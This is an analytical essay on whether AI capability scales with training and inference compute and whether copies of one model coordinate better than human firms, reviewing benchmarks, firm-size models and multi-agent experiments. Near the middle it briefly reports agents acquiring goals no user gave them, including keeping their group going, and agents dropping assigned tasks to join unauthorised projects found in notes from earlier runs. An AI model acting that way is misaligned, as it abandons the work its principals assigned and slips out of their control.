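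How developers divide their compute provides an indirect check. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that a developer who wants the most performance for its compute should give training a share of *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 1, that share is half, and a developer that used 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could switch to 10 and 10, serve its users equally well and save four-fifths of its compute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, and Epoch AI worked out from this that its yearly inference used about as much compute as its training. That fits a *c* near 1, but it is weak evidence because any *c* between 0.1 and 10 would keep the two amounts within a factor of ten of each other.

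There may also be no single value. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave five models of one family, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, simple exercises of adjustable length. In one, the model added up a list of numbers. The chance of a correct answer fell exponentially as the list grew, and the list length that set the rate of this decline rose with the number of parameters to the power 0.69, from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. But on the problems they got right, bigger models didn't use systematically fewer tokens, and each token took more computing power.

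Those results imply that a bigger model wastes inference compute on easy problems but saves a great deal on hard ones. This assumes that someone can recognise a correct sum, that failed attempts are independent, and that a model's compute per token is proportional to its parameters. For a list of 20 numbers, the smallest model gets a correct answer with about a twentieth of the largest model's compute. For a list of 200, it fails so often that it needs about 24 times as much. The two need equal compute at around 110 numbers. Ruiloba Portilla found a similar pattern in the gpt-oss models. Per extra token, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but less than the smaller on tau2-bench, an easier test.

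The increasing returns may be small or absent for work that current models already do well. They should be largest for work at the edge of what models can do. The trade-off is also hardest to measure there, because the weaker model may never succeed, however much computing power it uses.

### What one system gains from longer runs

The parallel exponent concerns copies, but an owner can also give one agent more inference compute for the same task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the return on this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual, and added earlier data on hacking tasks. An agent could submit answers repeatedly,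 and when its working memory filled up, it replaced older material with a summary. In half of the runs on the five benchmarks, the agent received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right.

They also reanalysed the runs to see whether a fixed number of tokens goes further in one long attempt or in ten short ones.

| Benchmark | Rise in token budget | Gain in points | Success, one long run | Success, ten short runs |
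|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

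Extra tokens helped a lot in mathematics and hardly at all in medicine, where every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. The FrontierMath figures come from only twelve problems and vary widely between models. In the column for ten short runs, a task counts as solved if any run was right, which assumes that someone can pick out the right answer. Even with that advantage, splitting the budget into ten runs added only 3 to 6 points on the three benchmarks where agents work with tools over many steps. Newer models gained less from splitting than older ones, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

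Newer models used extra compute better mainly because they solved harder tasks and succeeded more often. They also needed fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks in that analysis, though not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Epoch AI's derivation counts only savings on work the older model could already do, so it leaves out much of the benefit of better models.

The length of task an agent can complete gives a usable scale exponent, but a percentage score does not. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, also from 2026, estimated the length of hacking task, in hours of skilled human work, that an agent could complete 80% of the time. When the token budget per task rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, that length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best models. Tasks became seven times as long with twenty times the compute, which is an exponent of about 0.65.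 For one recent model, the length rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, an exponent of 0.6.

Those exponents describe the longest task within reach. An owner with many short tasks would do better to give each a small token budget. Across the hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens used in any successful run grew in proportion to human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task twice as long took 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb, thousands of tokens for a minute's work and millions for an hour's, suggests a steeper rise, so the relationship is only approximate.

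Growing spending on inference doesn't by itself show diminishing returns. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for the growth. AI may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, or its compute may cost more relative to paying a person for the same task. AI becomes less competitive with people on cost only in the second case.

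### Agents and people on the same budget

In July 2026, METR proposed a way to make that comparison directly. The method plots the improvement that people achieve on a problem against the money spent on them, and does the same for an agent, counting the cost of its experiments. Agents usually improve faster at first but level off sooner. The budget at which the two curves cross is the agent's "expenditure horizon". The agent is the better buy below that budget, and people are above it.

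METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes by April 2026. Using interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500, though it considers that figure very rough. The work needed for each 1% stayed about the same as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so returns to human effort did not visibly diminish over that range.

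Six AI models then worked alone from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each and 32 chips for experiments. METR retested their solutions and found that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise in the timings. Claude Opus 4.8 had cut the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, giving them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300 respectively. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of these two agents' ideas but described them as mostly "fiddling with knobs".

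The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. METR suspects that its setup was wasteful, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most bills. But the agents' curves were so flat by the end that cheaper experiments would barely have moved the crossing point.

An agent that beats one person on a $1,000 budget may not beat ten people when run ten times. METR explains this by comparing the work to apple-picking. An agent picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the higher ones, so a second copy finds nothing left to pick, while people can keep going higher. On this problem, adding inference compute to an unchanged model had lower returns than adding human effort, which is the opposite of what the case for an AI scaling advantage requires. Training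 made a much bigger difference, as the newer Opus model found real improvements where the older one had found none at any budget. METR's test can't show how much of that progress came from training compute, because better training methods and data could also have produced it.

The method also stops working if an agent beats people at every budget, because the curves then never cross. In that case, METR suggests comparing how much the agent and people each cost to get the same result.

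### Test scores, task lengths and discoveries

Much of the disagreement about returns to compute comes from measuring different things. On the o1 chart, each tenfold increase in inference compute added about 30 points to the score. Ord considers such logarithmic returns poor, because each further 30 points takes ten times as much compute as the last.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, drew a strong conclusion from diminishing returns. They used a standard formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

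loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where *C* is training compute. Twice the compute removes only 10% of the loss above the floor of 1.7. They compared a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a rival whose spending grows about 3.6 times a year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The rival's lead widens for about three years and then shrinks towards nothing, because both models approach the same floor. An older version of the formula puts the turning point at about ten years.

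Diminishing returns in loss are compatible with Epoch AI's result, because loss measures the quality of each prediction, while Epoch AI counts how much work of a given quality gets done. Gundlach and colleagues also limit their conclusion to models that learn to predict a fixed body of text, and are unsure whether it holds for models that learn from their own attempts at tasks.

A year later, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, showed how much the result depends on the measure. It proved that the gap between the two developers always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The same ability can be measured both ways. A model that goes from 99% to 99.9% correct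 gains less than one percentage point but makes a tenth as many mistakes.

Reducing errors matters most in long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one error ruins the whole task, the longest task it completes half the time has ln 0.5/ln *p* steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests hide the benefits of scale. They then tested models on the simple task of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but larger ones stayed accurate for more steps. When models could reason first, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps, and the next best, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 432.

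Sinha and colleagues showed that the formula's assumptions don't quite hold. Models that answered without reasoning made more errors when their earlier errors were in their context, and increasing model size didn't fix this. Reasoning models didn't have this problem.

Task length may not have increasing returns to compute, even though it has no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times more training compute. If halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can do, length grows as training compute to the power 0.15. Adding AISI's exponent of 0.65 for inference compute gives 0.8, so doubling both kinds of compute makes the longest task only 1.75 times as long. This is only a rough check, because it combines a theory about predicting text with measurements on hacking tasks and leaves out reinforcement learning. But it suggests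 that *a* could be below 1 even on a measure that makes AI progress look fast.

The value of an hour of work or a point of accuracy is a separate question. AI Impacts imagined that each doubling of hardware adds 20 points of IQ. Measured by IQ, this return is logarithmic and looks about as unimpressive as the o1 chart. But a mind 20 points above the cleverest human might solve problems that have defeated thousands of scientists. If every 20 points triple the number of discoveries, discoveries grow as hardware to the power 1.58; if they increase the number by only half, the power is 0.58. The test results are the same in both cases, but returns in discoveries are increasing only if every 20 points more than double the number of discoveries.

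Revenue can grow more slowly than output. Epoch AI's derivation holds prices fixed, but a developer that quadruples its output by doubling its chips may have to charge less per unit. If the price halves, revenue only doubles, so the exponent is 2 for output but 1 for revenue.

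## Why copies of one model might coordinate better than people

Human organisations lose output to limited attention, imperfect summaries and private career interests. Copies of one AI model start with the same trained weights and may avoid some of these losses. If they do, the parallel exponent *s* on joint tasks could exceed the human exponent *b*, giving AI a scaling advantage even without better training.

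An early version of this argument was about emulations, software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expected copies of one emulation to form "superorganisms", groups whose members would each accept deletion for the sake of shared aims. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, with help from Erdil and Besiroglu, later applied similar reasoning to the descendants of today's language models. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) imagined a company whose workers and managers are all AIs that can do basically anything a human can. He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

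### Copying the best worker

An AI firm could run as many copies of a model as its chips allow, whereas a company that finds an outstanding engineer can't copy her. Because the firm would spread the cost of training over all the copies, it could afford to give the model expertise in every relevant field and detailed knowledge of every system the firm owns. Patel thinks whole teams could be copied too, so a small group that had worked well together could take on a thousand projects at once. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, who can't be copied.

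Shulman pointed out that an operator could save an emulation's state when it was rested and concentrating, then give each short task to a fresh copy of that state. He guessed that this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Operators could also teach thousands of copies by different methods and use the best performers as templates for the next generation.

These are large advantages, but most of them don't affect the exponent. Shulman compared the gain from peak-state copies to a one-time flat multiplier. If every worker in a firm becomes twice as good, the firm produces twice as much at every size, and doubling its staff brings the same proportional gain as before. Copying does remove one cause of poor scaling in human firms, which often have to hire weaker candidates as they grow.

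A thousand copies of one worker can't make up for each other's weaknesses, because they are all good and bad at the same things. Imas and colleagues illustrate this with coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers, who score the reverse. They define a team's competence as the harmonic mean of its average scores, so the weaker skill limits the team's competence. A team of coders has a competence of 1.8, whatever its size. A team that is half coders and half writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scores 3 at both skills has a competence of 3, which is better than either specialist working alone but worse than the mixed team, and running more copies doesn't raise it.

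Imas and colleagues call the mixed team's advantage "mosaic intelligence", and there is some evidence that it matters for people. According to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work, they tested 100 people in six fields, from mathematics to culture, and found that a score in one field hardly predicted a score in another. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. Such a weak correlation between fields is surprising, because people who do well on one mental test usually do somewhat better on others. Matching people by their strengths would help less in a group where that held.

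An AI firm could train specialists. Patel expects the central model to produce smaller "distilled" copies with deep knowledge of one job, and he thinks they could still share most of their general knowledge because facts take little storage. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Shulman On Superorgs* that the emulation that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best emulation for that task. But a firm that uses specialists has to give up some of the sameness that was supposed to make coordination easy.

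Specialists made from one model may also share its blind spots. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one mistake in ten. If they err independently, only one mistake in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same ones, one in ten still gets through. Copies of a model fall between these cases, because language models choose their words partly at random and an owner can give each copy different instructions. The owner could also mix models from several developers, which would probably make the errors more independent but would give up the identical weights.

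### Handing over the whole of one's work

Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs write in *Transformative AI and Firms* that copying a model's weights also copies its tacit knowledge, the things it knows but can't put into words. People's tacit knowledge stays scattered among them. When an engineer leaves a project, for example, her successor never learns most of what she knew, even with her notes and a week of questions. Imas and colleagues add that one copy can give another its complete working state, including the code, the half-finished derivations and everything in its context window (the text a model can take into account at once). Patel expects models to exchange their internal numerical representations directly, leaving "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

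The argument that copies coordinate better than people is strongest when one copy hands its work to another. A second copy that starts from the first one's saved state has all the information the first one had. But if the two then work separately, each produces material that the other hasn't processed, and processing it takes compute even if nothing is lost in transfer.

Brooks's count of communication channels applies to copies too, so the amount they read grows quickly with their number. Suppose ten copies each write 100,000 tokens and then read everything the others wrote. Together they write 1 million tokens and read 9 million. A hundred copies would write 10 million and read 990 million. If reading a token takes as much compute as writing one, and each copy has a fixed amount of compute, a hundred copies that read everything will write no more in total than one copy working alone. The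 parallel exponent is then zero, even though every message arrives intact.

So copies also need summaries, and something like managers. Patel partly concedes this in a footnote, suggesting that firms may want to keep messages short because compression forces a sender to work out what matters. But an AI manager may be able to take in more than a human one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) note in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that models can already consider 200,000 to a million tokens at once, which is hundreds of pages to a couple of thousand. If one AI manager can follow the work of a hundred others where a person follows ten, an organisation of 10,000 needs two layers of management instead of four.

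Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, shows that coordination takes extra work even between identical programs. In his example, two components hold one bit each and must report whether the bits differ. A single process that holds both bits needs 5 operations. Two components with fixed roles, one sending its bit and the other working out the answer, need 13. Without roles, both send and both report, which takes 18. Identical components can't take different roles until they detect some difference between them, since otherwise both would take the same one. The task is so small that communication makes up most of the work, and two agents that each think for an hour between messages would lose a far smaller share of their time to it.

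In his next example, workers differ and nobody knows who suits which role, so finding the right assignment can take *n*(*n* − 1)/2 trials for *n* workers, or 45 for ten workers and 4,950 for a hundred. Replacing several workers at once means repeating part of the search. Identical copies can take any role, so they need no such search, but a firm that trains them as specialists has to keep track of which is which.

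### One objective for everyone

Patel writes that an AI firm would not have the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue aims other than their employer's. He imagines an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, whose copies replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers and review every change to its code. Shulman had already described how an operator might make copies loyal. The operator would test one saved emulation exhaustively in staged situations, start every copy from that version, and delete each copy after a limited time, before experience could change its values.

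In the earlier example based on Williamson's theory, perfect loyalty would remove the loss of control between layers of management, raising the scale exponent from about 0.95 to 1. That is a big gain for a firm with many layers, but it does not produce increasing returns.

Hanson doubted that shared values would achieve even this much. Two workers who want exactly the same thing can still duplicate each other's work if neither knows what the other is doing. He observed that both species and human organisations achieve much stronger loyalty in small groups than in large ones, which suggests that values are hard to keep aligned in large groups. He thought contracts and property rights would provide most of the benefits more easily. But he conceded that workers copied from one intensively trained emulation would find it easier to agree on values and would coordinate "a bit better" as a result.

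Identical weights don't guarantee identical goals either. An agent told to finish a feature by tonight and an agent told to keep the program free of errors will favour different choices, as two employees would. The owner can tell both to put the whole project first, but they still have to work out what that requires, and each sees only part of the project. Sunehag adds that groups of agents can acquire commitments that no user gave them, including one to keeping the group going. In July 2026, OpenAI agents dropped their assigned tasks to join unauthorised projects they had read about in notes from earlier runs.

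Patel accepts that one conflict of interest, between managers and shareholders, would get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the firm while the shareholders would know as little as they do now.

### Lessons learned once and used by all

If one copy works out how to fix a fault, every other copy could have that knowledge by the next day. In Patel's firm, the central model constantly sends out specialised copies and absorbs what they learn, through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights.

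Of the proposed advantages, this one is the most likely to raise *s* above 1, because it makes each copy more productive as the number of copies grows. Shared ideas can give a whole economy increasing returns in the same way, but that takes decades. Copies doing similar work would gain less, because they will often learn the same lessons.

Merging what the copies learn may also be hard. Hanson argued that once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to combine all their adaptations in one mind. He also argued that Shulman's method of keeping copies loyal, which deletes each copy before its values drift, deletes what the copy has learned, so a firm that relies on such resets will innovate much less.

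Language models already work much like this, since each new run starts from the same weights and keeps nothing from earlier runs unless someone saves it. Developers can let agents leave notes for later runs, but the agents of July 2026 found their unauthorised projects in such notes, so notes that pass on lessons can also pass on new goals. A more cautious firm could test each batch of lessons before building it into the next version of the model, as Shulman proposed for emulations. This slows learning, but the firm only has to test each batch once for every copy to benefit.

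### Knowledge outside the firm

Perfect communication inside a firm doesn't help with facts that nobody inside it knows. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never run an economy well, because the relevant knowledge is spread among millions of people who each know their local circumstances. For example, a shopkeeper knows which customer will pay more for peppermint ice cream, and a mechanic knows what an odd noise from a machine means.

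Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this argument in two ways. It turns more local knowledge into data that can travel, and it lets headquarters process more of what arrives. They model a headquarters that can follow *K* of its *N* branches. Let *J* be the factor by which joint direction raises the value of a local manager's effort, and *v* the share of that effort's value, before any gain from joint direction, that the manager could obtain alone. Central ownership is then certain to be more efficient if

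*J* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *v*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

In a chain of 100 cafés with *v* = 0.2, the condition requires joint direction to make local effort about 2.4 times as valuable if headquarters can follow only half of the cafés. If AI lets headquarters follow all of them, 1.2 times is enough. Central control can still be worthwhile below these values, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

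One precedent from well before modern AI is the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields, which in the 1980s used software at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough, bake and give away samples. This worked for routine decisions in similar shops. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect local control to survive longer where situations are rare and leave little data, where a reply from the centre would come too late, or where unforeseen events fall outside any agreement. Chatterji and colleagues add that dividing scarce resources among people with many different wants is a hard computational problem even for very advanced systems. Patel similarly concedes that the internal plans of firms that grow very large can drift away from reality unless profits and losses keep correcting them.

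Hayek's objection applies most strongly to retailing, construction and other work in the physical world, and less to writing software or proving theorems, where most of what a worker needs to know is already in digital form.

### A model of firm size with a threshold

Imas and colleagues put the difference between better workers and better coordination into a formula. Let *m* be the number of workers in a firm, human or AI, *L* their competence and *y* their average ability to coordinate. In the paper's illustrative economy,

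output per worker = *L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^*y* × 1/(1 + *m*).

The exponential term is the gain from dividing work more finely, which rises quickly in small firms and then levels off. The term with *y* is what each worker gains by building on colleagues' work. The last term represents attention, which each worker must spread over more people as the firm grows.

If *y* is below 1, attention eventually becomes the stronger influence. Output per worker peaks where the gain from dividing the work a little more finely just equals the net loss from having more colleagues, at a best size of

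*m* = 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1.

The twelve programmers in the earlier example had a *y* of 0.75, which is why they did better in two firms of six than in one of twelve. Each would produce 3.6 units working alone and 5.0 in a firm of six. In very large firms the exponential term hardly changes, so total output grows roughly as *m* to the power *y*. Coordination ability in this model is therefore the scale exponent of a large organisation, written as *b* for people and *s* for copies.

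| Coordination *y* | Best size | Output per worker when a very large firm doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 16% lower |
| 0.9 | 16 or 17 | 7% lower |
| 0.97 | 57 | 2% lower |
| 1 | no limit | almost unchanged |
| 1.05 | no limit | 4% higher |

In the formula, the best firm size doesn't depend on competence *L*. An AI with average human coordination, about 0.78 in this economy, does best in firms of about seven copies. Making it better than every human at coding and writing would raise each firm's output, but the best size would still be about seven. A model could therefore beat every expert on individual tests without making large AI organisations more efficient than small ones.

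The paper calls the level of ability at which *y* passes 1 "supercooperative". Below it, an industry expands by adding firms of the best size. Above it, a bigger firm always produces more per copy than a smaller one, so the biggest has the lowest costs. In a large enough market, almost all production then shifts to one giant AI firm. Small markets can still support human firms, because the giant can't sell enough there to use its advantage.

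The shift is sudden only in the limit, as the market grows without bound, and Imas and colleagues say that their result doesn't establish a jump in a finite market. This is because, under the formula, a firm's best size changes enormously near the threshold, but a firm of the wrong size loses little efficiency. In one of their illustrations, coordination rises from 0.9999 to 1.005. At 1.005, doubling a very large firm lowers its cost per unit by only about a third of 1%, so a firm a million times as large as its rival would produce about 7% more cheaply. Below the threshold, with a *y* of 0.97, a firm of 1,000 copies is seventeen times the best size, yet it produces only 5.5% less per copy than a firm of the best size, 57.

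Imas and colleagues stress that these results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts. They call their formula a little "ad hoc", and they expect regulation, competition between AI providers and capacity limits to prevent a single firm from taking over. The formula also assumes that *y* stays the same regardless of the group's size. If reading colleagues' work takes up more compute as the group grows, *y* will fall, and a team that passes the threshold when it is small may later drop below it.

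Imas and colleagues place present AI well below the threshold. They put the exponent for output against the number of agents at between 0.48 and 0.68, based on an analysis by Toby Ord, and cite studies in which agents working together lost context or misunderstood one another. If those exponents are values of *y*, the best team size is only two to four copies. It may be even smaller, because small teams in the formula still gain from dividing the work, so an exponent of 0.5 measured on a few agents implies a *y* below 0.5. However, Imas and colleagues warn that the estimate ignores speed, which is a main reason for running many agents at once. They want new benchmarks to measure how output changes with the number of identical copies when each copy has a fixed amount of compute.

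## Experiments that add more agents to a task

Few experiments so far have kept each copy's compute fixed, as Imas and colleagues recommend. Some instead keep the total budget fixed, so each agent in a team of four gets a quarter of the tokens. Others let the total grow with the team. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper, compares giving a fixed budget to one agent with dividing it among many. Many agents can produce less than one agent with the same total budget, even when *s* is well above zero. For example, if four times the tokens double a single agent's output, and four copies together produce 1.8 times as much as one, the single agent produces more from the same budget, although *s* is 0.42.

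Most of these experiments use models that were not trained to work together. How much adding more of these models helps depends mainly on whether they can attempt a problem separately, divide it up, or have to work through it step by step.

### Independent attempts and shared mistakes

Extra copies are easiest to use when each one attempts the whole problem alone and a reliable checker, such as a set of software tests, identifies a correct answer. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1%, this chance is 9.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred, so the exponent *s* is 0.98 over the first tenfold increase and 0.82 over the second. Further increases add little because the chance of success cannot exceed 100%.

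Copies of one model don't fail independently, though. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of problems on average. If it has a 10% chance on every problem, ten attempts at each will solve 65% of the problems. If it always solves the same tenth of the problems and never the rest, ten attempts will still solve only 10%. A single copy gets the same score in both cases, but *s* is 0.81 in the first case and zero in the second.

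Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how similar the answers of real copies are. They mostly used small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30. The questions came from MMLU-Hard and GPQA Diamond, which are multiple-choice, and GSM-Hard, which has word problems with numerical answers. Each copy answered alone and then revised its answer twice, after reading the other copies' answers (debate), only its own (self-correction) or answers to unrelated questions (control). The most common final answer became the team's answer. Total compute grew with the number of copies, and in debates each extra copy also gave the others more to read.

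Bertalanič and Fortuna ask how many fully independent agents would be worth as much as *N* real ones. Their formula for this effective team size is

effective size = *N* / (1 + *r* × (*N* − 1) × *N*^(−β)),

where *r* describes how alike the answers are and β how quickly the likeness fades as the team grows. For copies of Qwen2.5-7B debating GSM-Hard problems, *r* was 0.57 and β was 0.014. With 30 copies, *N*^(−β) is 0.95, the denominator is 1 + 0.57 × 29 × 0.95 = 16.7, and the effective size is 30/16.7, or 1.8. That agrees with the 1.79 they measured. When β is zero, the effective size can never exceed 1/*r*, however many copies the owner adds.

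Copies that only re-examined their own answers to the same problems kept more variety, with a measured effective size of 6.1, but much of that variety consisted of different wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna recorded only whether each copy was right or wrong, 30 of these copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

The copies shared mistakes even before they communicated. Bertalanič and Fortuna write that independent samples have no correlation by construction, but their own measurements contradict this. On MMLU-Hard, the first-round answers of Qwen2.5-7B had an *r* of 0.93 and a β of zero, so 30 copies working separately were equivalent to only 1.07 independent copies. That is close to the case in which a model either always or never solves a problem, where even a perfect checker has little to choose from. Debate can remove the remaining variety in the answers. After debating,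 30 copies all settled on the same wrong answer on 48% of the GPQA questions, compared with 11% for copies that had seen irrelevant material.

These figures somewhat overstate the problem. Copies count as agreeing even when they are right. A reasoning model that scored 87% alone on MMLU-Hard had an *r* of 1.00, but it had few errors left for a team to correct. Any group of solvers, human or AI, also tends to succeed together on easy questions and fail together on hard ones. After Bertalanič and Fortuna adjusted for difficulty, the correlation on MMLU-Hard between self-correcting copies fell from 0.87 to 0.33, although between debating copies it was still 0.74. They also used a fairly low randomness setting, which makes copies more alike.

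Mixing models from different developers seems to make their errors more independent, but the gain in these debates was small. With 30 agents drawn equally from Qwen, Llama and Ministral, the effective size rose from 1.12 to 1.34 on MMLU-Hard and from 1.79 to 2.25 on GSM-Hard.

Accuracy can still rise a lot when effective size does not. On GSM-Hard, the accuracy of 30-copy teams rose from 10% before revision to 28% after self-correction and 26% after debate. The gain evidently came from working through the problem again, and debate added nothing further.

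The paper's title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that each person pulls a rope less hard in a group than alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted a simpler formula, effective size = *N*^*t*, to his data and to two later studies of human groups. The values of *t* ranged from 0.49 to 0.90 for humans, while those for debating models were 0.01 on MMLU-Hard and 0.13 on GSM-Hard. These values aren't comparable, even though they look like values of *b* and *s*. The rope-pullers' forces add up, whereas a second correct answer to an exam question has no value once the team has the first. If the copies had each answered different questions, their exponent would have been close to 1.

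### Work that can be divided

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) directly tests how much it helps to divide a task among agents. Teams of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash built a mathematics library, a data-analysis pipeline or a set of computer drawings, and each agent knew its part in advance. The experimenters varied how much of the work could be done in parallel and compared each team's completion time with a single agent's, without holding total compute equal. Adding agents generally helped most when the work was most divisible, though results differed between models.

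Amdahl's law expresses the limit that sequential steps put on such gains. If a share *q* of the work divides perfectly, *n* agents finish at most

1 / ((1 − *q*) + *q*/*n*)

times as fast as one. The experiment used values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for *q*. At those values, four agents can be at most 3.08, 1.6 and 1.18 times as fast, which gives exponents of 0.81, 0.34 and 0.12. So *s* can differ almost sevenfold between tasks even if the agents are identical and waste no effort. It also falls as the team grows. With *q* at 0.9, going from four agents to sixteen raises the limit from 3.08 to 6.4, an exponent of only 0.53.

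Time is only one measure, and a team can also do better work than one agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, mostly of three or four agents:

- Independent agents worked alone, and the system joined their outputs together without comparing them.
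- Decentralised agents debated with one another.
- Centralised agents took instructions from an orchestrator, an agent that assigned the work and checked the results.
- Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and also let the workers exchange messages.

All of them had the same prompts and tools. The revised version of the paper covers 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | One agent's score | Relative change, worst to best team |
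|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

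Financial analysis suited teams because it splits into separate parts. A single agent looked at news, then company filings, then other material, and made little progress on any of them. In a centralised team, one worker took news and regulation, another took the filings and a third took the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. The centralised team scored 63.1% on average, compared with 34.9% for the single agent.

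It is less clear how much compute the teams used. Kim and colleagues tried to give teams and single agents the same budget, about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But they also report that across all six benchmarks, centralised teams had fewer than a third as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents, at almost the same success rate, which would mean the teams used about three times as many tokens. If the budgets were equal, teams would presumably do at least as well if every agent had a full budget. If the teams used three or four times as much, the comparison is already close to a measurement of *s*. Either way, the result for an orchestrator and three workers on financial analysis implies an exponent of about 0.43 or more.

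The paper's most robust statistical result is that teams stopped helping once a single agent scored above about 45%. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), is named after this effect. Part of the effect is arithmetic, because a score of 45% can't rise by more than a factor of 2.2. That doesn't explain why the teams got worse, which Kim and colleagues attribute to coordination overhead that continues when there is little left to gain. The threshold also depends on the tasks. A stronger model that no longer benefits from a team on today's software repairs may score below 45% on harder tasks, where a team might help it again.

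Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures are estimates, based on the records of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. But the teams' failure rates on the tasks were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents. Error amplification also did not significantly predict performance once the analysis included the other measures of coordination.

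In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Mixing strong and weak models usually didn't help. On the website benchmark, mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model.

Software development also looks easy to divide, since different agents can write different files. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for an effect like Brooks's law in teams of 1 to 32 agents. The agents ran on a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 model and built eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. Total token use rose with the number of agents, and tokens per agent were lowest at around eight. Wu and colleagues treat eight as the most efficient size, but tokens per agent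 could fall simply because each agent had less to do. They also didn't measure how complete or how good the applications were at each size, so *s* can't be estimated from their data.

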